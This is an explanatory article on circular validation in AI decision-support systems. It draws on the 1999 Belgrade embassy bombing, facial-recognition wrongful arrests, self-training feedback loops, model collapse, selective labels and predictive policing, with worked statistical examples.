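# Circular validation in AI decision-support systems

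## What is circular validation?

Circular validation means checking a system's outputs against evidence that depends on those outputs or comes from the same source. The term applies especially to decision-support systems, which rank, flag or recommend while a person formally decides. Such a system might score loan applicants or flag hospital patients who are likely to deteriorate. Organisations usually check whether the software is right by comparing its output with some record. If the record's content comes from the software or the data behind it, the record and the output will tend to agree whether or not either is correct.

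Circular validation predates AI decision-support systems. One well-documented case is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia.

### The embassy in Belgrade

In March 1999 the military command was looking for more targets, and the CIA, which did not normally put together its own target packages, proposed the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement (FDSP), a Yugoslav agency that dealt in military equipment. CIA director George Tenet told the House intelligence committee what happened next in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

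The CIA had the FDSP building's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but needed coordinates for a guided bomb. None of its three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997, marked the building, so an intelligence officer estimated its position with land-navigation techniques that the US military teaches for locating distant or inaccessible points. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering's explanation to the Chinese government, describes the procedure. The officer started with the known addresses of three buildings about a mile to the east, two hotels and a party headquarters, and drew lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti to estimate the house numbers there. This method works only if parallel streets follow the same numbering, with odd and even numbers on the same sides, and in New Belgrade they did not. The officer identified the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres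 from the FDSP building, as the target.

The CIA reviewed the target in three meetings, but nobody there explained or questioned the method. The agency then sent out the package without warning how rough the position was. From then on, Tenet said, the misidentification "took on the mantle of fact".

Reviewers at the US European Command then checked the coordinates on the target sheet against a database and found that they matched. An analyst at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, the government's map-maker, had entered the information in the database. "Such a circular process did not uncover the original error", Tenet told the committee. He did not say where the analyst's entry came from, but the word "circular" makes sense only if it came from the same misplaced address. A match between two records with the same source shows only that someone copied the information correctly.

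The reviewers also looked for embassies, hospitals, schools and places of worship near the target. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy still had it at the site it had left in 1996, some four miles away, although the phone book had the correct address. Having several databases did not help, Pickering explained, because they "were not independently constructed" and so repeated the same outdated address.

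On the night of 7 May a B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the building, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff.

An intelligence officer with no role in the targeting came close to preventing the strike. He heard about the nomination by chance and remembered seeing information a few years earlier that placed the FDSP a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples. That evening he found something that supported his memory, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on, and when he reached the task force again on 7 May, the aircraft was already on its way. He did not know the building was an embassy, but he had information from outside the target package, and the reviewers had only the package.

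None of them asked how the CIA had found the building. Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre (1999) explained in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* that officials approving a target normally took its location as given. The target folder did not describe the CIA's method, and he thought senior officers would have objected if it had. Tenet said that "everybody assumed someone else would validate it".

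Jon Lindsay, who served as a US Navy intelligence officer during the Kosovo war and later wrote *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020), calls this pattern circular reporting. Each review relied on the one before it, and the growing number of supporting documents "created the illusion of multiple validations", as Lindsay put it in a line quoted in *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay on American targeting. On its briefing slide, the target looked as thoroughly checked as the hundreds that caused no trouble.

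No AI was involved in this case. People made the error using maps and a few reference points, and other people failed to catch it. The case is a good place to start because officials publicly described each check in the chain.

Nearly all of that description comes from one government, and China's foreign minister rejected it in June 1999. That October the *Observer* and the Danish newspaper *Politiken*, citing NATO sources, reported that the strike was deliberate. Twenty years later, the BBC's *The night the US bombed a Chinese embassy* reported that both reporters stood by their story, and that former NATO officials pointed out that no clear evidence for it had emerged. The agreement among official accounts adds little support, because they draw on roughly one source. At Tenet's hearing, Hamre said he was working from the same evidence as Pickering. A committee at the International Criminal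 Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later repeated the phrase "circular process" almost word for word, but it relied essentially on public documents and spoke to nobody who had directed or carried out the bombing. An accident still looks like the better-supported explanation, since the claim that the strike was deliberate rests on people who would not go on the record.

### What makes a check circular

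A simple test of a check is whether its result would have been different if the output were wrong. The comparison at European Command fails this test. If the officer's lines had led to a bakery, the sheet and the database would have agreed on the bakery, and repeating the comparison would not have revealed the error.

Independent evidence, the opposite of circular evidence, has errors that are unrelated to the system's errors, given the true answer. Two good thermometers in the same room can be independent even though they agree nearly all the time, because both follow the temperature. They are not independent if one tends to read too high when the other does. Independent evidence also need not be precise. The officer who telephoned Naples had only a vague recollection about a building a block away, but it was stronger evidence than a database match exact to the last decimal.

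In practice, circular validation is a matter of degree, since most checks share something with what they check. It is also easy to confuse with three more familiar problems.

Circular validation is a flaw in how an output is checked, so it can occur even when the output is accurate, and an output can be inaccurate without it. NATO attacked more than 900 targets in the campaign, and according to Hamre the embassy was the only one misidentified during target development. Yet the officials who approved the other targets did not normally question their positions either. Those positions were correct because somebody earlier in the process had located the targets properly, not because of the approval step. A check that cannot catch errors will still look reliable as long as the work before it is good. Pickering said that the long run of correct locations had given everyone high confidence in the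 procedures for both finding and verifying targets.

Overfitting happens when a model learns the accidental quirks of its training data, so that it does well on those cases and worse on new ones. Testing a model on its own training data is therefore circular, but this form of circularity is easier to detect because fresh cases expose it. The standard remedy is to hold back some of the data and test on that. Held-back data does not help when the records themselves are wrong. If a clerk has misfiled one type of case for ten years, a model trained on eight years of the files will reproduce the mistake, and a test on the remaining two years will mark the mistake as correct.

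Repeating a measurement is honest if people report it as a repeat. Weighing a parcel five times on one scale averages out random error and shows how consistent the scale is, but it cannot show that the scale reads 200 grams too high. A second officer repeating the street-number method in Belgrade would probably have arrived at the embassy again, which would have shown that the method was repeatable, but not where the FDSP was.

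### Four routes to circularity

The check may share a source with the output, as in the Belgrade case. This happens more easily with software, because one database can feed both the recommendation and the screen on which a person reviews it. An outdated database entry also preceded the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, according to *Kill Chain*. In the extreme case, the output is used as evidence for itself, as with the US Air Force's counts of trucks destroyed in the Vietnam War.

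Sometimes the outcome is visible only where the system acted. For example, a bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan. If its software wrongly rejects reliable applicants, the bank will have no repayment records that reveal the mistake. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes recorded only in cases that the system or its users acted on.

Acting on a system's output can also change the outcome. If a program warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and the patient recovers after nurses step in, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Acting on the output can also make a system look more accurate than it is. If police send more officers to a neighbourhood because of a forecast, the officers will record offences they would otherwise have missed, and the forecast will seem to have come true.

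Finally, the checker may make the same mistakes as the system, even though no data passes between them. Two doctors who trained from the same textbook can misread the same unusual scan. Similarly, an LLM judge (a large language model that grades another model's outputs) may share that model's mistakes if both learned from much the same text. Statisticians call errors correlated when two checkers go wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce. This route is the hardest to spot from an organisation chart, because the system and its checker may look entirely separate there.

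### How evaluators measure accuracy

An evaluation compares outputs with something, ideally the ground truth, which is the actual state of affairs the outputs are about. In Belgrade, the ground truth was which building housed the FDSP. Evaluators rarely have the ground truth, so they use a reference standard, the best available measurement that stands in for it. The European Command used a database entry. A visit to the site would have been a far better standard because, according to the BBC, the compound had a bronze plaque at the entrance and a large red Chinese flag flying more than ten metres up.

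The usual measures are easiest to understand with numbers. Suppose a tax office's software flags 100 of 1,000 returns for audit and, for now, that the ground truth is known.

| | Understates income | Honest | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the system flags. Here it is 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are true, here 60 out of 100, or 60 per cent. Evaluators report both because the plain percentage of correct answers can mislead. This software is right on 940 of 1,000 returns, but a system that flagged nobody would be right on 920.

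Most systems produce a score and let someone else choose the threshold for flagging a case. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank cases, without fixing that threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If the flag itself is used as the only score, the table gives 80 × 920 = 73,600 pairs of one dishonest and one honest return. Only the dishonest return is flagged in 52,800 of these pairs, and 20,000 are ties, so the AUROC is (52,800 + 10,000) / 73,600, or about 0.85.

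Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the software gives every flagged return a 60 per cent chance of being dishonest, it is well calibrated for that group, because 60 in 100 of them are. Calibration can get worse without any change in ranking. For example, halving every probability keeps the returns in the same order, and so leaves the AUROC unchanged, but makes the probabilities far too low.

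Errors in the reference standard distort all of these figures. Suppose the tax office audits only the flagged returns and records the rest as honest. The 20 dishonest returns that the software missed are then counted as honest, so measured sensitivity rises from 75 to 100 per cent and AUROC from 0.85 to 0.98. Suppose also that the auditors can see the flag, and that in half of the 40 false alarms they agree with it and record an offence that did not happen. Measured precision then rises from 60 to 80 per cent, although the software has not changed. A version that overconfidently gave each flagged return an 80 per cent chance of being dishonest would now appear perfectly calibrated for that group.

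## How does one error come to look well confirmed?

One error can come to seem well supported in two ways. People or software may count the same evidence several times, or a system may learn from its own output, so its mistakes become training data.

### Three reports or one

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much repeated counting matters. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 1 per cent is 1 to 99. Each new report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the report is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

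Suppose an analyst sees a 1 per cent chance that a warehouse holds weapons, then receives three reports that it does, each ten times as probable if the weapons are there as if they are not. If the three sources work independently, the odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, then 100:99, then 1,000:99, which is a probability of about 91 per cent. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, they would have followed it whatever the warehouse holds, so their likelihood ratio is 1. The odds stay at 10:99, and the probability is about 9 per cent. An analyst who mistakes the copies for independent reports would still put it at 91 per cent.

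Often nobody knows whether one source copied another. Suppose each source, working alone, would report weapons 80 per cent of the time when they are present and 8 per cent of the time when they are not. If there is an even chance that the second source copied the first, the likelihood ratio of its report is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.08), or about 1.7, compared with 10 for an independent report. Even a one-in-ten chance of copying cuts the ratio to about 4.8. The ratio falls this much because a copied report would agree with the first even if the warehouse were empty, and independent false alarms are so rare that even a small chance of copying is a more likely cause of false agreement. The database match in the Belgrade case warranted a ratio close to 1 for the same reason.

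### Data incest

Engineers who combine readings from networks of sensors call this problem data incest. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) explains that it arises when information can travel from one source to the same recipient by two paths, so that the recipient counts it twice. People make the same mistake. In an example from *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013), a customer gives a restaurant a poor rating, comes back later, finds that someone else has also rated it poorly, and takes this as confirmation. If the second customer was following the first one's rating, the first customer is counting his own opinion as independent evidence.

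Suppose a sensor estimates a position with variance σ², meaning the average squared error. The average of n independent estimates of that quality has variance σ²/n. Averaging n copies of one estimate gives the same estimate, still with variance σ², but software that assumes the copies are independent reports σ²/n. If it receives nine copies of a position with a typical error of 10 metres, it reports an error of 3.3 metres.

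In most real cases, the estimates' errors are partly correlated. If n estimates each have variance σ² and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. This never drops below ρσ², however many estimates there are. With a correlation of only 0.2, averaging any number of estimates reduces the variance no more than averaging five independent ones.

Loops make the problem worse. Suppose two robots start with independent estimates, each with variance σ², and repeatedly exchange and average them. The first exchange halves the variance. Later exchanges add no information, because both robots already hold the same estimate, but each one halves the reported variance again. After ten exchanges the reported variance is σ²/1,024, while the true variance is still σ²/2. New evidence then does little to correct any error in the estimate. Standard fusion software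 weights each source by its stated precision, so it would give a new, independent sensor reading with variance σ² about 0.1 per cent of the weight instead of the correct one-third.

One solution is to keep track of where information came from. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) advises robots to exchange, where possible, only what each measurement adds to what was already predicted, since these additions are closer to independent than complete estimates are. Often the history is lost, though. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann presented a method for that situation, covariance intersection, in 1997. Ordinary fusion of two estimates with variances v₁ and v₂ adds their precisions, so that 1/v = 1/v₁ + 1/v₂. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them:

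1/v = ω/v₁ + (1 − ω)/v₂

Here ω is a weight between 0 and 1, normally chosen to make the result as precise as possible. Because the weights sum to 1, copies cannot add precision, so combining two or two hundred estimates with variance σ² still gives a variance of σ². As long as no input's variance is understated, the result's precision is never overstated, whatever the correlation.

Covariance intersection wastes information. It treats all its sources as totally correlated and so gives pessimistic answers, as *State Estimation* (2026) points out. If the two estimates were independent, their average would have a variance of σ²/2, but the method would still report σ². It does better when the sources have different strengths. Suppose one sensor is accurate to 1 metre north–south and 10 metres east–west, and another is the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives about 1.4 metres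 in both directions, compared with 1.0 metre for fusion that assumes independence. That loss is modest, and the result is far better than relying on either sensor alone. But if the original position was wrong, the fused one will be wrong too, with a more realistic margin of error.

### The witness and the lookalike

Police use of facial recognition can produce the same double count with a human witness. The software compares a picture of the suspect with a database and returns similar faces, most or all of which belong to other people, as the ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, notes. Police may then put one of these faces in a photo lineup among others that look less like the suspect. The witness picks the closest likeness, and the police count this as corroboration, even though the software returned that face because of the same likeness.

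Suppose, for illustration, that a witness picks the culprit's photo 60 per cent of the time when it is in the lineup. If police found an innocent suspect for a reason unrelated to appearance, such as a car registration, the witness might pick that person 10 per cent of the time, so a pick has a likelihood ratio of 6. If software chose the innocent suspect as a lookalike, the witness might pick that person 50 per cent of the time, which lowers the ratio to 1.2. The witness may be equally honest and sure in both cases.

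In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, for allegedly trying to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, over 300 miles from his home. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, a sheriff's office employee had run grainy surveillance photos through a facial recognition program, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant employee then picked his photo from a lineup, and police obtained a warrant using only the match and that identification. The lawsuit, ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), alleges that this witness had not seen the crime. According to Biometric Update, the State Attorney's Office indicated that it had filed no charges and that the arrest would be erased from Dillon's record.

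When Dillon sued in June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counted over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The ACLU of Georgia attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups tainted in this way. Both counts include only cases that came to light, so they are probably too low. They also don't measure how often such searches lead police to the right person.

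New cases keep appearing, and some rest on less evidence than a tainted lineup. US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 after a facial recognition mistake, and she spent months in jail, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio proceed against a detective accused of relying solely on a software match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Much then depends on what counts as corroboration, because a witness who picks the lookalike chosen by the software might qualify while adding almost no evidence. Osorio cleared himself by showing that he was not at the bank when someone presented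 the fraudulent cheque, which was evidence unrelated to his face.

Detroit changed its procedure in 2023 after the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, whose matched photo police had shown to a carjacking victim. The police chief compared this to putting "a suspect's twin in a lineup" and said existing policy already prohibited it, Biometric Update reported. The department now required two captains to review warrant requests. It also required sequential double-blind lineups, in which the witness sees one photo at a time and the officer running the lineup does not know which person is the suspect. Blinding prevents the officer from giving hints, but the witness can still mistake a lookalike for the culprit, so the prohibition on showing matched photos matters more.

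### Errors in a chain

Double counting is different from the ordinary build-up of errors along a chain. Suppose a system passes each case through six stages, each right 95 per cent of the time, and a mistake at any stage spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the final output is right about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶). The output is less reliable than any one stage, but the process isn't circular, and a sound evaluation would detect the lower accuracy.

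An error starts to look well confirmed when someone treats the six stages as six checks on the same claim. Six independent checkers who each miss an error 5 per cent of the time would all miss it only about once in 64 million cases. An organisation that thinks its chain works this way will be almost certain of the result, when the true figure is 74 per cent.

Correlated errors affect the two calculations in opposite ways. If all six stages go wrong on exactly the same cases, the chain's success rate rises from 74 to 95 per cent. If all six checkers go wrong on the same cases, they miss an error one time in 20 instead of one in 64 million. Shared data or training may therefore help a production process while severely weakening the checks on it.

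### Learning from its own labels

In these examples people or software count fixed evidence too often, but a system that learns from its own output changes the evidence itself. In a common technique called pseudo-labelling, developers train a model on a small set of labelled cases, let it label a larger set, keep the labels it assigns with high confidence, and train it again on everything. This often works, because the extra cases carry real information about what the data look like. It fails when the model is confidently wrong. If an insurer's model wrongly labels every claim from one garage as fraud with high confidence, those claims will pass the filter, and the next version will learn from what appear to be hundreds of confirmed frauds. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Retraining does little to correct the error, because it pushes the model towards agreement with labels that the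 model itself assigned.

A filter helps only if it can distinguish good output from bad. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested this with four small code-writing models over five rounds of retraining. In each round the current model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the selected programs became training data for the next round. Some filters were external, such as a check that the code compiled. Another, the self-filter, kept the quarter of 20,000 programs that the model itself scored highest. By the fifth round, on one of the models, only 32.0 per cent of the programs kept by the self-filter would run, compared with 33.4 per cent with no filter and 89.8 per cent with the compile check. On this measure, the self-filter did no better than accepting every program.

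Song and colleagues also prove why this can happen. If a reviewer gives nearly the same score to everything the generator is likely to write, selecting by that score leaves the training data unchanged. However, the self-filter finished ahead of external checks, with the highest score on the main programming test in three of the four models, though every method left the models worse than they started. For the model described above, the share of problems solved fell from 37 per cent to 12 per cent with the self-filter, 10 per cent with the compile check and 4 per cent with no filter. Self-review evidently preserved something useful, even after it had stopped screening out code that would not run.

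### When bias settles and when it grows

Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto worked out when such a loop stays stable in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022). In their setup, each round adds m new cases labelled by people and k labelled by the current model to a growing dataset, and developers then retrain on all of it. If a model's output can exaggerate a bias in its training data by at most δ, the total bias can never exceed δ × (m + k)/m. They call δ calibration error, though it concerns overall proportions, not predicted probabilities.

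To derive the formula, suppose the model's bias has settled at b. In the long run, a share k/(m + k) of the training data has that bias and the human-labelled rest has none, so the data have an overall bias of b × k/(m + k). The model adds at most δ to this, and solving for b gives the limit. The limit is 2δ if people label half of the new cases and 5δ if they label a fifth, and there is no limit if they label none.

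The size of δ depends partly on how a model handles uncertainty. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photos of female health workers that don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse, where nurses are twice as common. A model that always picks the likelier label will label everyone a nurse and be right 67 per cent of the time, but its labels will corrupt the next dataset by leaving out the doctors. A model that labels a random two-thirds of the photos "nurse" and the rest "doctor" will be right only 56 per cent of the time, but it will preserve the proportions.

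Their experiments cover both outcomes. In one, half of all images showed dogs, and the model's share of dog labels rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even when the model labelled 80 per cent of new images. Accuracy also improved, because the dataset was growing. Another experiment used photos of activities in which about 70 per cent of the people were labelled female. The first model already labelled 90 per cent as female. After 16 rounds, that share had risen to 97 per cent when the model supplied 80 per cent of new labels, and to 95 per cent when it supplied half. With δ at 20 points, the formula's limits lie above 100 per cent, so it could not rule out any increase.

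A circular evaluation would have hidden most of this error. In the latest batch of photos, people supplied a fifth of the labels, of which 70 per cent are female. The model supplied the rest, of which about 97 per cent are female, so the combined figure is about 92 per cent. Tested against the whole batch, the model would seem to overstate the female share by 5 points, rather than the true 27.

### Model collapse

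Generative models, which produce text or images, can lose whole parts of what they once learned. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) named this model collapse. In its account, a model first loses the rare cases in the original data, and later generations drift towards a narrow range of output that has little in common with that data.

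Chance alone can make rare cases disappear when models train on other models' output. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the disease. A successor that copies the observed frequencies would give it a probability of zero, and no later generation could bring it back. Imperfect models and training methods add further errors. Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on text from the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each round, however, performance declined only slightly.

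Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, built their reply on that point. Many of the alarming results assumed that each generation's output replaces all earlier data, whereas on the internet new text piles up beside the old. They trained small language models both ways. Test error rose with each round when data were replaced, but stayed level or fell when data accumulated. For a simple linear model they also proved how error grows, shown here as a multiple of the first model's error:

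| Rounds of training | Data replaced | Data accumulated |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

With accumulation, the output added in round i makes up only 1/i of the data, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error. This keeps the total from ever passing π²/6, or about 1.64, but does not bring the error back down. In one type of image model, however, error kept rising slowly even with accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

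Part of the dispute since then has been about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term across 28 papers. Two groups looked at the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the accumulation paper, judge a catastrophic failure of future models unlikely but expect rare cases to be lost.

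Researchers also disagree about model collapse. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, showed that in a regression setting as little as 1 per cent synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, still describe recovery as nearly impossible.

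The most recent theory is more hopeful, within limits. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) studied a simple statistical model that trains on real and generated data without distinguishing between them. They proved that any fixed share of real data in each new batch, however small, eventually leads to the right answer. But learning slows down once more than half of each batch is generated. Under their assumptions, halving the squared error eventually takes about 32 times as much data if 90 per cent of it is generated, compared with twice as much if less than half is. The source of the synthetic data also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks in which a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, provided the other model draws only on stable sources.

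Keeping real data in the training mix seems to prevent runaway collapse, and AI models have kept improving as generated text has spread. The loss of rare cases is the more credible danger, and some newer work, such as *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), tries to forecast it. The loss barely changes average scores. If one patient in 1,000 has a rare disease and a retrained system misses every such patient, its accuracy falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point. If the test cases also came from an earlier model that had lost the disease, its measured accuracy would not fall at all.

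## What happens when a system decides which outcomes are ever seen?

A decision-support system often determines which of its mistakes people will find. When people check only the cases it flags, those it missed may never enter the records its developers use to test or retrain it.

Suppose an insurer's software screens 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. It flags 50 per cent of the fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and clears 98 per cent of the honest ones (its specificity). It therefore flags 100 fraudulent claims and 196 of the 9,800 honest ones.

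| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 100 | 196 | 296 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,604 | 9,704 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

If investigators open only the 296 flagged claims, measured sensitivity rises to 100 per cent, as it did for the tax office. It would also be 100 per cent for a much worse program that caught only ten of the 200 frauds. Measured precision is still correct at 34 per cent (100 out of 296), because it depends only on flagged claims. An organisation that investigates only flagged claims can therefore learn how many of its alarms are false, but not how many frauds it misses.

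### Checking some of the rest

Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. It arises when only some of the patients who take a new test also get the reference standard, and the new test's result influences which ones do. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a method of correcting for this bias, which works if at least some patients with a negative result also get the reference standard.

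In the insurance example, suppose investigators check all 296 flagged claims and 970 of the others, and find ten frauds among the 970. Counting only the checked claims, the software caught 100 frauds out of 110, a sensitivity of 91 per cent. But the 970 claims stand for 9,704. If 10 in 970 of them are fraudulent, the software missed about 100 frauds, and its sensitivity is 100 out of 200, or 50 per cent. In symbols, with F for flagged, N for not flagged and Y for fraud:

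sensitivity = P(F) × P(Y | F) / [P(F) × P(Y | F) + P(N) × P(Y | N)]

The two fraud rates, P(Y | F) and P(Y | N), come from the checked claims, while P(F) and P(N) come from all 10,000.

The correction assumes that, among claims with the same flag, whether a claim is checked is unrelated to whether it is fraudulent. If the choice depends on something in the records, such as the size of the claim, analysts can do the calculation separately for large and small claims. But they cannot adjust for an investigator's hunch. If investigators chose the 970 unflagged claims that seemed most suspicious to them and found 40 frauds, the formula would give 400 missed frauds and a sensitivity of 20 per cent. If they checked no unflagged claims at all, the formula could not be used, because P(Y | N) would be unknown.

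Medical datasets often make matters worse by recording untested patients as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, note that doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular disease, so a model trained on such records may recommend testing women less often. Even fewer of their diagnoses would then be recorded. Their method estimates the missing diagnoses and adjusts for how likely each patient was to be tested. It narrowed the performance gap between groups in simulations and in a sepsis task built from hospital records. They had to simulate part of the data because nobody knows the true diagnoses of real untested patients. The method has no data to learn from for types of patients whom doctors never test.

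### What a model learns from selective labels

The same problem affects training. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) illustrates it with a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives over 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and only the investigated reports have county data on whether the child was placed outside the home within the next two years.

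The county wants to know P(Y | X), the probability of outcome Y given everything in the records, X. A model trained on the investigated calls instead estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that a worker decided to investigate. The two probabilities can differ widely if workers notice things that aren't in the records. Suppose 100 calls have identical records, and workers investigate the 20 in which the caller sounded frightened. Ten of these lead to a placement, and four of the other 80 would have if investigated. The true rate is 14 per cent, but the model estimates 50 per cent for every call with those records.

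If workers used only recorded information to choose which calls to investigate, the standard correction would be to weight each investigated call by 1/P(D = 1 | X), where P(D = 1 | X) is the probability of investigating a call with recorded information X. If workers investigate one in five calls of a certain type, each investigated call counts five times. The correction fails when the probability is zero. New Hampshire, for example, may deny bail to anyone arrested for murder, so its records may contain no evidence of how such defendants behave on release.

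De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling these gaps with the experts' judgement. Where workers almost always dismiss a type of call, the developers record the outcome as negative and train on that. This made little difference with the real Allegheny data, because workers rarely dismissed calls so consistently. The researchers also made a partly artificial version of the data, in which workers confidently and correctly dismissed many more calls. In that version, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, and testing it on investigated calls did not reveal the problem.

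The remedy treats agreement between experts as a sign that they are right, so if all the call workers share a blind spot, it enters both the training data and the test. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave it to future work. The outcomes the county does see are also imperfect measures of abuse, because officials decide on placements and some abused children stay at home. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) treat selective labels and measurement errors like this as separate problems that can occur together, so solving one may leave the other in place.

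### Patrols and recorded crime

Selective labels do more damage when a system keeps learning from them. The best-known example is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols. Officers record crimes where they patrol, and those records go into the next forecast.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. In the model, a city has one officer and two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

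Suppose first that the two areas have the same crime rate. The share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, A's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. An accidental early lead never corrects itself, because each area produces records in proportion to the patrols it gets.

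If the crime rate is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, the officer eventually goes only to B. Suppose the urn holds equal numbers of each colour. New records then arrive in the ratio 10 to 11, which reflects the true crime rates. But once the urn reaches that ratio, B has both more crime and more patrols, so new records arrive in the ratio 100 to 121. B's share of new records is always larger than its share of the urn, so its lead keeps widening.

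This can take a very long time when the rates are so close. Starting from a large and equal number of balls, B's recorded crime would have to grow about 177,000-fold (3¹¹) before its share rose from a half to three-quarters. The process is faster if the areas differ more or the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions using estimates of drug crime for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. The correct share of patrols for the first area was 56.7 per cent, but within 1,000 simulated days its share in the urn was rising towards 100 per cent.

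Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, because people can report them wherever the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first area 59.9 per cent of patrols, only about three percentage points too many. This assumes that residents of both areas report crime in proportion to how much there is. The researchers also replaced the urn with the published algorithm of PredPol, a widely used commercial system. It still seemed prone to runaway feedback, even with many reported crimes.

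The proposed correction discards some of the discovered crimes. If the officer patrols area A on 90 per cent of days and area B on the rest, the software keeps only 10 per cent of the crimes found in A and 90 per cent of those found in B. Records from A then enter at 0.9 × 0.1 times A's crime rate, and records from B at 0.1 × 0.9 times B's. Both multipliers are 0.09, so the mix of records comes to reflect the true crime rates. On average, this has the same effect as weighting each record by the inverse of the chance of a patrol. Survey statisticians use the same weighting when some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

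In simulations, the correction brought both the urn and PredPol's algorithm close to the right split, though PredPol's forecasts stayed noisy. The correction cannot help with an area that police never visit. It also assumes that an officer is equally good at finding crime in both places, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail otherwise.

### The Oakland simulation and its critics

Ensign and colleagues built on *To predict and serve?* (2016), the study that brought this loop to wide attention. In it, Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared Oakland's police records of drug crime with an estimate of actual drug use, which they made by applying a national health survey to a simulated population of the city. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as other areas.

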